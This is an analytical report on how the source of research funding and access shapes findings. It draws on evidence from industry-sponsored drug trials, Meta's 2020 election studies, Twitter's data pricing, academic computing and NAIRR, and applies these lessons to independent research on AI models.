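Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship, because companies pay for many trials of their own products and most trial reports name the funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

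The reviewers reported their results as risk ratios, meaning the share of company-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
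| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64% of company-sponsored trials did. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate for this ratio and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to use.

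The reviewers found that company-sponsored trials and other trials did not differ in how they assigned patients to treatments or in whether they reported outcomes selectively. Company-sponsored trials were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. The flaws covered by standard bias checklists therefore don't explain why company-sponsored trials had more favourable results. Choices made before a trial starts might explain it, such as which rival drug to compare with, at what dose, and which questions not to study.

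Suppose a company could commission ten studies of its product, five of which would produce unfavourable results. It approves four of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones. Every study is honest and competent, so a reader who checked each paper would find no errors, but 80% of the published results favour the company. A company may also correctly predict which drugs work and pay only for trials of those, which would raise the share of favourable results without distorting anything. The reviewers concluded that an industry bias exists, but observational comparisons like these can't fully separate the two explanations.

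Newer figures show the same pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of the 106 funded partly by industry. These were among the most cited trials of their time, so they probably include more successes than a typical set would.

The incentive carries over to AI. A developer that pays for a study of its own safety filter can have the filter tested against weak attacks, much as a drug company can have its drug compared with a weak rival. But the ratio of 1.27 doesn't apply to AI research as a whole, because some studies have no clear winner and loser as a drug trial does. A study of how a model does addition, for example, has no result that the developer would want to hide. The risk of bias is greatest when a study tests a safety claim that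 the developer has already made in public.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of a technology company opening itself to outside researchers is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Facebook (2020), now Meta, promised that the researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals. It also planned to release de-identified data and invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly.

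Wagner attended 350 online meetings, watched more than 500 hours of work and conducted 41 interviews. He discussed his findings with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that other companies and academics shouldn't copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

Meta paid for the study. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the research design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. But refusing the money meant they could not analyse the raw data themselves, as academics who become temporary employees of a platform can. They could only check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. A company can, however, give outsiders employee-level access without putting them on its payroll, as METR's terms at Anthropic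 show.

Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also limited which experiments the academics could run. They could show some users posts in chronological order or ask them to deactivate their accounts. Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these would reduce polarisation, but Meta declined. The studies could therefore show whether existing features mattered, but not whether a different design would have worked better.

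One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, since another team in the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outside researchers can't ask precisely for data they don't know a company has.

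The order of publication also mattered. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platforms first. They told Wagner that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The reasons for the order may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them, and the academics agreed to it. But a broader paper on Facebook's information ecosystem had to wait, even though its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it for tenure.

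Registering hypotheses in advance stops researchers from changing their analysis after seeing the results. It doesn't affect which hypotheses a company allows or which papers are published first. It also didn't stop Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, from presenting the results as further evidence that the company's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

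Only well-funded academics could afford to refuse Meta's money. They paid for their own research assistants and a public relations firm, which Wagner said scholars in many other countries couldn't do. The work was also slow, with a working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) coming out almost five years after planning began. Frontier models change even faster than platforms, which Munger (2025) argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* change too fast for anyone to replicate such studies.

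This is one project with one observer, and nobody ran the same studies without Meta's control for comparison. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Wagner also found Meta mostly kept its promises. That makes the case more useful, because it shows how a company can steer research even when it behaves fairly well. Meta set up no similar partnership for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press.

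The embedded assessments at OpenAI resemble Meta's project in that OpenAI selects the training run that METR will study and the employees whom Apollo may interview, while the outsiders choose their methods. But anyone can repeat a prompt experiment while the model is available, whereas repeating an experiment on Facebook's users requires Facebook's cooperation. The developer's permission therefore matters less for black-box studies than Meta's permission did, but just as much for studies of a model's internals.

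### The end of free Twitter data

Twitter is an example of a company that replaced free researcher access with paid access. Until 2023, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free, and for a low price they could get a live sample of 10% of all tweets, or roughly a billion a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter told researchers it would end free academic access.

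The new plans for large users cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to a letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that Nieman Lab covered. The most expensive plan offered 80% fewer tweets than the old 10% sample at about 400 times the price, or about 2,000 times as much per tweet. One month on the cheapest of these plans cost more than the $32,500 software bug study described earlier.

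In September 2023 the Coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters, where Dang reported the results. Researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. Some had moved to other platforms (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023). Researchers also told Reuters that the restrictions made it harder to trace false information during fast-moving events, such as the Hamas attack on Israel that October (The Japan Times, 2023).

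The Coalition had campaigned against the new prices, and people who had lost a project were probably more likely to answer its survey. The total combines cancelled and modified studies, and the number of studies under way is unknown, so it isn't possible to calculate what share the change affected. Most respondents also feared that the company would sue them, so price wasn't the only reason for researchers to stop. Still, a hundred disrupted studies is a large number for a survey of this size.

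AI researchers would probably lose fewer small studies if free credits ended. Developers sell access by the token, with no $42,000 minimum, and the price of a given level of capability keeps falling. Studies that need a great many replies would be affected most. A team measuring a one-in-a-million behaviour, which costs about $2 million, would have to stop when the credits ended.

The team could switch to an open-weight model, much as some Twitter researchers switched platforms. It might then finish its paper, but the paper would be about a different model. That works if the question is about language models in general, but not if it is about the product that millions of people use.

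### How much computing academics have

When access is scarce but not for sale, someone has to ration it. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports on a survey of 229 people who work on language processing in universities and companies. Of these, 62% could use fewer than eight graphics chips, while fifteen people had access to 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 chips, an average of about 640 each.

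*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academics. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, usually on machines their institution owned, and very few respondents rented cloud computing. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it may have attracted people who felt they lacked computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers had no cloud budget.

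Four Nvidia H100 chips have 320 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 320 billion parameters would fill that memory and leave no room for the text it processes. The typical respondent therefore couldn't run the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, let alone a trillion-parameter model, but could comfortably study one with 70 billion parameters. This probably steers academics towards smaller models, though the figures cover only chips, not the projects that people gave up.

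Shared national computers help, though well-equipped universities account for most of their use. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive US category, made up about 71% of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. R1 universities employ many of the people who do computing research, so these figures don't prove that reviewers favour them. Only the rejection rates would show whether other applicants do worse.

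Some academics get more computing power by working with companies or sending students there as interns. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, warns that researchers can't always publish or share the resulting work. A company that provides computing power may therefore also control whether the results are released.

### Which projects NAIRR supports

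NAIRR applicants propose their own questions, but in its first call, in early 2024, the NAIRR Pilot favoured projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The theme included testing and evaluation, interpretability, resistance to attacks, and ways to make models follow societal values. Fit with this theme was the first review criterion, and the programme would consider other fields only "secondarily". Projects had to finish within six months and publish their results.

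The first 35 projects in the National AI Research Resource pilot covered a mixture of topics. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions language model safety, privacy and synthetic data, but also permafrost mapping, aquatic sciences, medical imaging and agricultural pests. It doesn't give the number of projects in each group.

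NAIRR's emphasis later changed. Granted AI, which lists grants for applicants, describes a call for twelve-month projects on scientific discovery, automation, sensitive data, open-source tools and workforce training. Safety isn't on that list, although interpretability, security and trust remain one of NAIRR's official goals. In 2024 the Department of Energy traced the pilot to President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, while NSF now ties NAIRR to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The change of government is a plausible reason for the new topics, and a public panel's preferences may change before a long research project ends.

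There appears to be no published count of NAIRR projects by field, so the share on safety, evaluation or interpretability is unknown. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features five projects from more than 600 teams. One found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Another is NDIF, the shared service for studying models' internals. The other three concern crop pests, cancer treatment and a simulated environment where AI systems tie and untie knots.

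The 40% share (two out of five) comes from projects NSF chose to show the programme at its best. Even if NSF had picked them at random, a sample of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* is a better guide to what NSF funds, though its data predate ChatGPT's effect on research budgets. The federation's analysts searched for AI grants from NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, drew 100 at random for each year, and sorted them by reading titles and abstracts. They estimated that 10% to 15% of AI funding went to projects focused mainly on trustworthy AI, which covers interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. Including projects with a partial focus raised the figure to about 18%.

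Robustness received about 6% of the money, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. The small shares are uncertain because many of the 100 abstracts for each year had nothing to do with AI, so a 2% share probably rests on one or two grants a year. The analysts also warn that the sorting depended on their own judgment. They found no sign that NSF's growing emphasis on trustworthy AI in its strategy documents had raised the total share over the five years.

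Someone could apply the same method to NAIRR, since the pilot promised to post every project's title and abstract. NSF's own evaluation may not show how much of the programme went to each topic, because its plan for fiscal 2026 proposed studying either the lessons or the early results from a single priority topic.

### What is known about AI research itself

The most direct evidence is Bucknall and Trager's count of 66 safety papers. Excluding papers on models built in-house, nine of the 11 interpretability papers used openly released models, while five of the 10 evaluation papers used a model behind an API. By choosing which models to release openly, companies influence which ones interpretability researchers study.

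Developers also restrict their contributions to certain topics. Anthropic reserved its NAIRR contribution for climate research, so researchers couldn't use it to study Claude's flaws. OpenAI's largest contribution suited AI researchers but excluded chemists.

Developers have limited what outsiders could examine in other cases too, including through OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation and Midjourney's account closures. Nobody has collected such cases systematically, and there is no record of projects that researchers never proposed, so the known cases can't show how often this happens.

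A funder can also influence research by paying for a benchmark. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on them. The problems were useful to the whole field, and the funding doesn't mean the scores were wrong. But the funding did help make advanced mathematics one of the skills on which people compare frontier models.

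### Why company money can still be worth having

Wagner criticizes Meta's partnership with academics, but he says they couldn't have written their papers without it. Companies have also paid for much of the research on models' internals. More than half of the interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, which leaned toward industry, used models built in-house. Google DeepMind gave away the sparse autoencoders it trained for *Gemma Scope*, and few universities could have afforded to make them. If public funders spend only about 2% of their AI money on interpretability, refusing company support could leave the field much smaller.

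The alternative to a company-paid study is often no study at all. A finding that hurts the company that paid for it is especially credible, because the company had reason to prefer another topic. Readers need more context to judge a favourable finding, including which requests the company turned down. Transluce's plan to list its approved and declined requests would help provide that context.

Public panels and charities also have preferences. NAIRR first favoured safety and later scientific discovery. Charities answer to their donors, and a fund set up to prevent catastrophes has little reason to pay for a study of how chatbots affect schoolchildren's writing. Researchers who depend on a single payer will shape their proposals to suit it.

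A developer's preferences can restrict research more than a funder's can. A researcher whom NAIRR rejects can take the same project to a foundation, a university or another government agency. But a researcher whom OpenAI rejects can't study GPT-6 Astra's activations, because only the developer can provide deep access to a closed model. At least for research on closed models, a legal right of access would therefore do more for independence than an equally expensive grant programme.

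### The likely effects of each payment model

The table shows how each way of paying probably affects research. "Measured" means someone has counted the effect or the scheme's own terms show it. "Inferred" means the effect follows from those terms or from evidence in another field. "Conjectured" means only the payer's incentives suggest it.

| Who pays | Who chooses the question | Work it favours | Work it tends to leave out |
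|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with credits or seats | Researcher, if the developer accepts the application (measured) | Black-box studies and use of the model in other sciences (measured) | Findings that embarrass the developer (conjectured) |
| Developer, under the EU Code | Evaluator, if the question concerns a systemic risk (measured) | Tests for catastrophic risks (inferred) | Other topics, and models no longer on the market (inferred) |
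| Developer, hiring its reviewer | Law or contract (measured) | Checks of the developer's safety framework (measured) | Harsh conclusions (inferred) |
| Donors | Evaluator, within limits the developer sets (measured) | Loss of control and other extreme risks (inferred) | Topics that few donors care about (conjectured) |
| Industry levy | Officials, under the levies that exist now (measured) | Government supervision (measured) | Research that outsiders design (measured) |
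| Public computing | Researcher, if a panel approves (measured) | Applied science and work on open-weight models (inferred) | Internals of closed models (measured) |
| Researcher's own grant, at list price | Researcher, if the grant funder agrees (inferred) | Small, short studies (inferred) | Large samples and constant monitoring (inferred) |

No existing scheme pays for long studies. NAIRR's allocations last up to a year, Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months, and Transluce's lasts six weeks. A researcher who wants to track how one developer's models change over three years would need several renewals, and the developer could refuse any of them. A levy could fund a three-year project from the start, but existing levies pay only for government work.

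Replication probably has even less support, though how much of it these schemes have paid for is unknown. NAIRR's first call scored proposals on their "potential for near-term progress", which repeating an earlier experiment is unlikely to offer. Journals prefer new results, and a developer gains little when researchers retest a fault that it says it has fixed.

Research on older models also depends on someone keeping them running. No single team would pay about $210,000 a year to repeat one experiment, so a public or levy-funded host would have to let teams share a model, as NDIF does with open-weight models.

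Findings that embarrass the payer are hardest to protect when a developer chooses the projects, because a right to publish doesn't help a researcher whose application the developer rejected. Public schemes also carry some risk. Staff from NAIRR's partner companies help allocate what their companies donate, so a company could argue against giving its credits to a known critic. There is no documented case of this, and NSF could prevent it by letting partners comment on technical feasibility but not on the choice of topic.

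Research on topics outside catastrophic risk depends mostly on public money, because the Code, the FRONTIER Act's reviews and METR's plans all focus on safety. Of the schemes in the table, public computing gives researchers the widest choice of subject. A linguist who studies how models represent grammar could apply to NAIRR for computing time to run an open-weight model. The linguist would still need Anthropic's permission to find out whether Claude represents grammar the same way.
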